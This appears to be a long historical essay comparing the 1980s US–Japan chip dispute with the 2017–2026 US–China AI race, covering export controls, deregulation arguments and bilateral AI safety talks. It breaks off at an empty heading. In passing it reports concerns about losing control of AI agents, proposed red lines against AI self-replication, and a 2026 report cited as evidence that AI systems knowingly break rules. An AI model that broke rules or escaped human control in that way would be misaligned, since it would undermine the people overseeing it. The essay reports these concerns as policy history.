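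In February, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, argued that American forces relied on better technology to defeat larger enemies, that this technology depended on electronics, and that electronics depended on chips. It reasoned that a country could lead in chips only if it made them in large numbers, which required commercial sales. Since American companies were losing those sales, the task force concluded, the military would soon depend on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips.

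The report was more careful than many warnings about Japan. It described American dependence as "modest today" and called it a gross oversimplification to blame the problem on unfair foreign behaviour. But its forecast relied on the claim that microprocessors and other advanced chips were "very likely to follow DRAMs" abroad, which did not happen in the following years. American companies moved into these products, which were more profitable than memory, and by 1993 they again had the largest share of the world chip market. The board's worry about factories proved more accurate, although the most advanced production eventually moved to Taiwan and South Korea rather than Japan.

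The task force's chairman, Norman Augustine, was president of Martin Marietta, the company that was building DARPA's self-driving vehicle. He presented the task force's case to a Senate committee on 3 March 1987, the same day that Robert Noyce of Intel appeared for the SIA, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987). Chipmakers had an obvious interest in the subsidies that the task force proposed, but the Pentagon had its own reasons for concern. It bought only about 3 per cent of the world's chips by number, so its orders alone could not sustain the industry.

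The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair became public that spring. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a company half owned by Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the controllers. The sales broke the export controls that Western countries and Japan had agreed to apply to the Soviet bloc, and Toshiba Machine had used false descriptions to get its export licence. American officials said that smoother propellers would make Soviet submarines harder to hear.

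How much the machines helped is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before they arrived. But the breach was real, and it gave Congress a security reason to punish a company Americans already knew as a leading maker of DRAMs. Several members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and US government purchases of Toshiba products, both for three years.

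The same 1988 trade act contained the Exon–Florio amendment, which Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild had helped to inspire. It lets the president block a foreign takeover of an American company if there is credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and other laws are not enough to prevent it. George Bush became the first president to use it in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state company to sell an American maker of aircraft parts. The law remained in force long after the fear of Japan that helped to produce it had faded.

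### SEMATECH

The Defense Science Board's main proposal was a manufacturing institute that chip companies would set up and the Pentagon would support with $200 million a year for five years. The companies had been planning something similar. In August 1987 they founded SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", which soon had 14 members. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the government paid just under half through DARPA. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

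SEMATECH was based in Austin, Texas, like the older research consortium MCC, but it concentrated on how to make chips rather than on new kinds of computer. It aimed to make the United States the world leader in chip manufacturing by 1993, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). One early task was to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.8 to 0.25 thousandths of a millimetre, so that more circuits would fit. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies and took what they learned back to those companies.

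By 1991 SEMATECH was spending more than half of its money on projects with the companies that make chipmaking equipment, because American chipmakers had been turning to Japanese suppliers. Micron and two other members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose. Smaller companies also objected to the minimum fee. Intel, however, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for the roughly $17 million a year it paid.

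Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to measure SEMATECH's effect by comparing its members with other American chip companies. They found that members spent about 1.4 percentage points less of their sales on research than they would have without SEMATECH, a saving of roughly $300 million a year. They concluded that members were sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately. If so, the companies had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and the subsidy was unnecessary.

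Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, dispute that reasoning. Companies that agree to fund research of general benefit may spend less in total if little of what each one learns reaches the others, so a fall in spending doesn't show why they joined. Flamm and Wang also point out that members paid more than before once federal money ended in 1996. This is good evidence that members found SEMATECH useful, but weaker evidence that the subsidy was needed, since companies willing to pay the full cost in 1997 might have paid more of it in 1987.

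There is little reason to think that SEMATECH caused the American recovery. The industry's profits began to improve in 1988, before the consortium could have changed many production lines. The dollar had fallen sharply since 1985, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and demand was shifting from memory to microprocessors. The Japanese industry history group SHMJ attributes Japan's decline in the 1990s partly to its companies' failure to profit from the personal computer boom. SEMATECH may have helped American manufacturers catch up in quality, but nobody has shown that it made more than a modest difference to their market share.

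Rivalry also limited cooperation at SEMATECH, although in research rather than safety. In 1988 SEMATECH rejected an application from the American subsidiary of a Japanese chipmaker. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi, and Flamm and Wang as NEC. SEMATECH's founders had limited membership to American-owned companies because they wanted to beat the Japanese. Once the fear of Japanese competition had faded, SEMATECH began to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and it reorganised as International SEMATECH in 1999. A few years later, five of its 13 members were foreign.

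### The case for the trade agreement

Defenders of the 1986 agreement can point to the foreign share of Japan's chip market, which more than doubled after the United States obtained a numerical target. In 1983 MITI had privately promised to encourage Japanese companies to buy more American chips, but it named no figure, and little changed.

| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
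| April–June 1986 | 8.5% |
| January–March 1987 | 9.0% |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6% |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4% |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2% |

The foreign share of Japan's chip market might have risen anyway if Japanese companies had begun to need more of the chips that Americans made best. Irwin, a critic of the agreement, finds little evidence for this. He attributes the rise mostly to pressure from MITI and to American companies' greater efforts to sell in Japan. A weak Japanese economy helped the share reach the target at the end of 1992. It fell to about 18 per cent in the middle of 1993, but was still about twice what it had been in 1986.

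The case for the price floors is weaker but still respectable. The floors helped keep Texas Instruments and Micron in the DRAM business, and Micron is now one of the world's three largest DRAM makers. They also encouraged the Korean companies that ended Japan's dominance. Without the floors, a few Japanese suppliers might have driven out the remaining competition and then charged high prices for much longer than they did in 1988.

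It is hard to know how likely that was. Samsung was already making DRAMs before the agreement, and American negotiators had not set out to help Korea. The price floors also protected a product that most American chipmakers had abandoned, and they recovered by selling other products. The target for Japan's market was probably worth more to them than the price floors, and it cost American computer makers much less.

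### How the dispute wound down

Computer makers did more than diplomats to end the price floors. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group to represent companies that bought chips, and it opposed renewing the agreement in its existing form. The US trade representative told the chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences. The two industries agreed in October 1990 to drop the price floors and keep the 20 per cent target. In June 1991 the United States and Japan signed a new five-year agreement on those terms, which also ended the last of Reagan's tariffs. The original agreement's rules on sales in other countries had already been dropped, because an international trade panel ruled in 1988, after a European complaint, that Japan's monitoring broke trade rules.

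By the time the second agreement expired on 31 July 1996, American chipmakers were ahead again, and Japanese companies were more worried about South Korea. Japan refused to accept another market-share target. In August the two countries agreed on regular talks between governments and a new industry body, the World Semiconductor Council. The American and Japanese industry associations that had fought over section 301 founded the council. European, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined within a few years, and China's joined later.

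### The agreement on perfluorocarbons

The council's members soon took up an issue unrelated to trade, the industry's greenhouse gas emissions. Chipmakers use perfluorocarbons and similar gases to etch patterns into silicon and clean equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts their average warming effect at 10,000 times that of carbon dioxide over a century, and some stay in the atmosphere for 50,000 years. In April 1999 the council's members agreed to cut their emissions of these gases to at least 10 per cent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used very little of these gases in 1995, so they measured their cuts from later years.

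The target covered total emissions, not emissions per chip, so companies had to meet it while their output was growing fast. By 2010 they had cut emissions by 32 per cent. Japanese companies cut theirs by 50.6 per cent, according to JEITA, the successor to the Japanese association that had helped to found the council. They switched to gases that do less harm or break down more completely during use, and installed equipment to destroy what was left.

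Companies calculated most of these figures instead of measuring their chimney emissions. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 kilograms of a gas and 40 per cent of it breaks down during production. If equipment then destroys 90 per cent of the remaining 600 kilograms, 60 kilograms escape. If the gas has 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide per kilogram, that equals 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The percentages for each gas came from standard tables, which JEITA attributes to the UN climate panel's 2006 guidelines. Each national association added up its members' results and reported the total.

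This method protected trade secrets, because no company had to publish how much gas it used or what for. Outsiders therefore had to trust the companies' records and the standard percentages. The United States has since required large chip factories to report their emissions individually.

Companies that had fought over DRAM prices could agree on a target for cleaner production partly because cleaner production did not help a rival design a better chip. They bought much of their equipment from the same suppliers, who were more likely to develop cleaner machines if all their customers wanted them. The council's members wrote the target into the industry's shared technology forecast, which EPA (2016) describes as looking 15 years ahead, so suppliers knew what to prepare for.

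They also had reason to fear regulation. Governments had already made them give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change covered perfluorocarbons. If only one country had imposed strict limits, its chipmakers would have paid costs that their competitors avoided. A common target reduced that risk. EPA's *Basic Information* partly credits a voluntary American programme that began in 1996 and encouraged companies elsewhere to start their own.

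The timing also helped. In 1987 American chipmakers feared for their survival and asked Washington to punish Japan, but by 1999 they led the industry and met their Japanese counterparts every year. No similar offer is recorded from the height of the dispute, so nobody knows whether the rivalry would have blocked one. But the companies were still competing hard in 1999 when they accepted a limit on their total emissions, with no penalty for missing it.

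## How the story of a US–China AI race took hold, 2017–2026

By the time American and Japanese chipmakers agreed to cut their emissions, few Americans still expected Japan to overtake the United States in technology. China later replaced Japan as the feared rival. In July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan.

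China had already had its own scare in 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's best players of Go, a board game that began in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment". Americans then read the Chinese plan as a challenge. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, so it could expect to profit if the Pentagon accepted the comparison.

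AI companies began to use the story too. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that strict American rules on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. His prepared notes included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

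### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission warned about China's progress but also proposed official talks with China and Russia on AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, thought these proposals had received too little attention. They compared the alarm over China with earlier fears of the Soviet Union and Japan, and asked what it would mean to "win" at a broad set of statistical methods.

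The final report, in 2021, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission.

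Feigenbaum had similar interests in the 1980s, and in both cases they are little evidence of whether people meant what they said. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway, because the technology was improving quickly.

### The chip controls

People with less to gain financially made the most consequential American policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, rather than aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead. In October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

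Transformer traces the policy to officials who had worked at the National Security Commission or at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would dominate permanently. The officials gained influence from the policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the Georgetown centre and had links to the AI company Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, also wanted tight controls. These controls help American AI companies by holding back Chinese competitors, but they deprive Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of a large market. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

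CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains the reasoning behind the controls. A government can limit advanced AI by limiting chips, because training takes so many of them, about 25,000 for GPT-4 and perhaps millions for a model in 2030.

The rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts chips that exceed limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their connections to other chips |
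| October 2023 | It drops the connection test, which Nvidia had met by selling China chips with slower connections |
| January 2025 | Biden extends licensing to most of the world; Trump withdraws the rule in May |
| April 2025 | Trump stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| July 2025 | He allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | He agrees to sales of the much stronger H200 under certain conditions |
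| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Both sides of the American argument over selling AI chips to China cite the race, so the idea of a race gives the government little guidance on whether to sell them. Supporters of export controls want to keep China from reaching AGI first. Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America wins if the world, including China, builds on American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how Washington's security experts were annoyed when sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China resumed within weeks of a White House plan subtitled "Winning the Race".

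China's response has also weakened the argument for selling it American chips. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid them even when they could get them legally.

The US Commerce Department published its latest rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, days before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The 132-page rule tries to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries that they are not allowed to buy. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", so the idea of a race to superintelligence has entered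 the wording of trade regulations.

Ordinary politics may explain the timing better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just resigned after reports of, among other things, a relationship with an associate of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) notes that the case drew public attention to the Commerce Department when the administration was already divided over chip sales.

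### From a "Manhattan Project" to the Action Plan

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

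That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. He told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's long report contained little evidence of this. Congress has not created such a programme.

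On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had trained its base model on about 2,000 slowed-down Nvidia chips, and put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The year before, his firm had paid for a campaign against a Californian safety bill, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

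DeepSeek's success, like Sputnik, was real evidence of ability, but people used it to support views they already held. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 appeared, as his party had promised the previous July, so R1 cannot have caused the decision. Amodei argued that DeepSeek made chip controls more important. In its advice to the White House that March, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

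The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". It proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres and discourage state laws on AI, and AI companies had asked for much of this. Several of the officials responsible, including Sacks, had worked in technology investment, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. The plan did not treat all safety work as an obstacle to winning, since it also supported research on understanding and controlling AI models and testing them for security risks.

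Some promoters of the race have also warned about it. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, Wang, Schmidt and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published a strategy paper warning that officials afraid of losing the race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

### The case that the race is real

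Both governments expect AI to change warfare. China's armed forces have made "intelligentised" war part of their doctrine, and in 2023 the Chinese ambassador told the UN Security Council that military AI might transform how countries fight. Pascal and Hwang wrote in 2019 that AI would only gradually improve existing weapons, but few people then had to consider models that could plan a cyberattack. A country that falls far behind in such tools could be in danger even if no one builds a superintelligence.

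A more ambitious argument is that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, which speeds up progress and increases the leader's lead over its rivals. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, until it can disarm even a nuclear rival with little harm to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built.

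A simple calculation shows why a short lead might matter. Suppose an AI's ability, on some scale, doubles every six months, and the second country is seven months behind. The second country has about 45 per cent of the leader's ability. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month and the lag stays at seven months, the second country has less than 1 per cent. But the lag could shrink if the follower steals or copies the leader's methods, or if the leader runs short of chips and electricity.

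Some statements from China support the story of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged his colleagues to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI is a "commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

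### The case that it is mainly an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has called the race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction". He accepts that the US and China compete, but concludes that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting global dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they point out that a US government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to have let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

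Chinese policy documents fit this view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a crash programme would require.

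The three sources for this case are not independent. Transformer based its article on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues also cite. Published plans can also mislead, as Soviet promises about germ weapons did, but chips and power stations are harder to hide than fermentation tanks.

The evidence supports the view that the US and China are racing to develop commercial and military applications of AI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence.

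### How large is the gap?

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led its nearest Chinese competitor by 2.7 per cent in March. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still finds a gap when it combines many tests into one index. In its index, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have followed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

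These findings conflict less than they seem. In its 2025 edition, Stanford took the figure from a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 figure comes from the same website and the top scores are around 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points. Under the usual formula, users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference between two good models, so a model can be only slightly behind in votes but several months behind on difficult work.

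A company's own tests can also make its model look better than it is. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that an independent index placed Kimi K3 third in the world, behind two American models.

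The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-speed memory, which Chinese factories cannot yet make in large enough quantities.

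Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured its cooling equipment from satellite photographs and worked out how much heat it could remove. From this they estimated that the computers in four buildings could use 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. The three buildings that were running had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true number could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

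Satellites helped end the missile gap scare, and these photographs are similarly useful against exaggeration, but they don't show hidden chip purchases. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power.

Spending shows the same imbalance. Stanford puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Private investment understates China's effort, because the state pays for more of it. Hart reports that Chinese officials plan to spend $532 billion over five years and reach 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030, though the report comes from a minor news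 site and needs confirmation. If the officials count speed as Nvidia usually does for the H100, the target equals about ten million of those chips, or roughly five times what China had at the end of 2025. That would be a very large investment, but it could serve factories and hospitals as easily as a superintelligence project.

China also has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of the country's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI.

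China's low computing power is weak evidence of low ambition, because American chip controls are partly responsible for it. Without them, China might have built far more. But if computing power decides the outcome, China is in a poor position to win a near-term race to superintelligence. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would be close behind while America had a large lead in chips.

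### The race as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google and OpenAI asked the federal government to override or limit state AI laws, and both cited international competition.

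Abiri argues that sacrificing safety for speed makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down a great deal, and the lead is worth more than the safety lost. He disputes all three. He answers the first with Stanford's earlier figures, which show the American lead falling from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The figures are a fair reason not to rely on a lasting lead, but someone who believes in the race could also read them as a reason to hurry.

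China also regulates AI, which complicates the American argument against regulation. In 2023 its regulators dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help the industry. Services offered to the public must still file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow political rules on content. Chinese companies produced DeepSeek and Kimi under these requirements, which are in some ways stricter than anything in American federal law.

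The race argument does not always succeed. In 2024 Andreessen's firm and others used it against California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1, after objections that it would stop states from protecting children and artists.

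Opponents of regulation would have had other arguments without China. Companies dislike rules that cost them money, and many Republicans oppose regulation in general. The race argument probably helps opponents most with politicians who worry about security and might otherwise favour stricter rules, but nobody has measured how many votes it has changed.

### The Paris statement

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes on AI.

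Vance was clearly concerned about rivalry with China, but that may not have been the deciding reason for refusing to sign the statement. He also complained about European rules on American technology companies. The new administration disliked UN processes and the statement's language on inclusion and the environment, and it was leaving other international agreements unrelated to AI. It would probably have refused to sign even if China had no AI industry.

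The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough about national security. Some critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, which the government denied. If the critics were right, the American view of the race influenced Britain indirectly, but no published record shows that it did.

Little safety cooperation was lost either way. The statement was not binding, and people worried about severe risks from AI criticised it for giving those risks so little attention.

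### The renamed safety institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and AI helping people make weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted economic growth and good relations with Trump and the AI companies, and "security" was an easier word to defend to them. The institute continued its work on dangerous AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an incident report it published in 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules.

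The American institute changed more, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Both duties reflect a view of AI as a national contest. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the change mainly as an end to censorship and regulation in the name of safety. Trump was also undoing much of what Biden had created, and early in 2025 his cost-cutting department had tried to dismiss every federal employee still on probation, including, according to Rendall and colleagues, most of those who worked on AI.

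A Republican administration might therefore have renamed or shrunk the institute even if it had not feared China. The change also did not close a channel to Beijing, because the international network of safety institutes that the United States had convened in November 2024 had no Chinese member.

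## US–China talks on AI safety, 2023–2026

American and Chinese officials began talks on AI safety in 2023, when many people in Washington already believed that the two countries were racing. Over the next three years, the two governments signed a declaration of concern and promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel for telling each other about dangerous events involving AI.

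### The first talks

The British government invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. China, the United States and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with AI companies to test new models before release.

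The declaration set no limits on AI, but it led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China is one of about 30 countries that nominated experts to advise him.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed in California to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. Rivalry may be why the talks went no further, since both complaints were about it. But the American election six months later may also be a reason, and no published record shows that either side turned down a concrete safety proposal.

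The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored a non-binding General Assembly resolution proposed by the other. In March 2024 China backed an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI.

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change, because American policy already said so and China had announced no plan to do otherwise. The statement also did not cover AI that analyses radar and satellite data, which could give a human commander a false warning. Still, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States that July, so even a limited agreement on nuclear weapons was progress.

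The US and China revisited the idea of regular talks when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it.

### What unofficial dialogues produced

Scientists, former officials and company staff from both countries met unofficially throughout this period. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had quietly sent people to Geneva in 2023 to meet Chinese experts.

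Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others started a more public series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they urged governments to set up national AI safety authorities that would work together on incident reporting and contingency plans.

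The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run another dialogue since 2019. Its members drew up a shared glossary because American and Chinese experts sometimes meant different things by the same term.

The two governments have not adopted the red lines. The Venice proposal resembles the incident channel the governments agreed on two years later, but there is no record that officials got the idea from Venice, and anyone who knew about the 1963 hotline could have thought of it. The dialogues have helped more clearly by giving each country experts who can explain such measures at home. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two sides only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

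### The September 2026 agreement

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not accept the proposal at once. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

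Bessent explained the proposal to CNBC. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he wanted the two governments to agree on how to handle the main risks, including attacks by non-state groups and the loss of control over AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. He expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI.

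| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

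The two sides differ most obviously in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had told his administration to use "super intelligence" instead. In official American usage, "super intelligence" therefore means AI in general, not only AI far more capable than people. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry listed no such agreement, and Chinese officials have continued to call the technology AI.

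The American and Chinese governments have published different wording, which is probably harmless while each knows what the other means. But a government that did not want to report an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. American and Japanese officials argued for years over the word "expectation" in their 1986 chip agreement, even though both sides were working from the same word.

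Chinese officials described the agreement as the start of broader cooperation, which is more ambitious than anything in the White House's passage on AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, and that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October he proposed that they discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

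### Did the November exchange take place?

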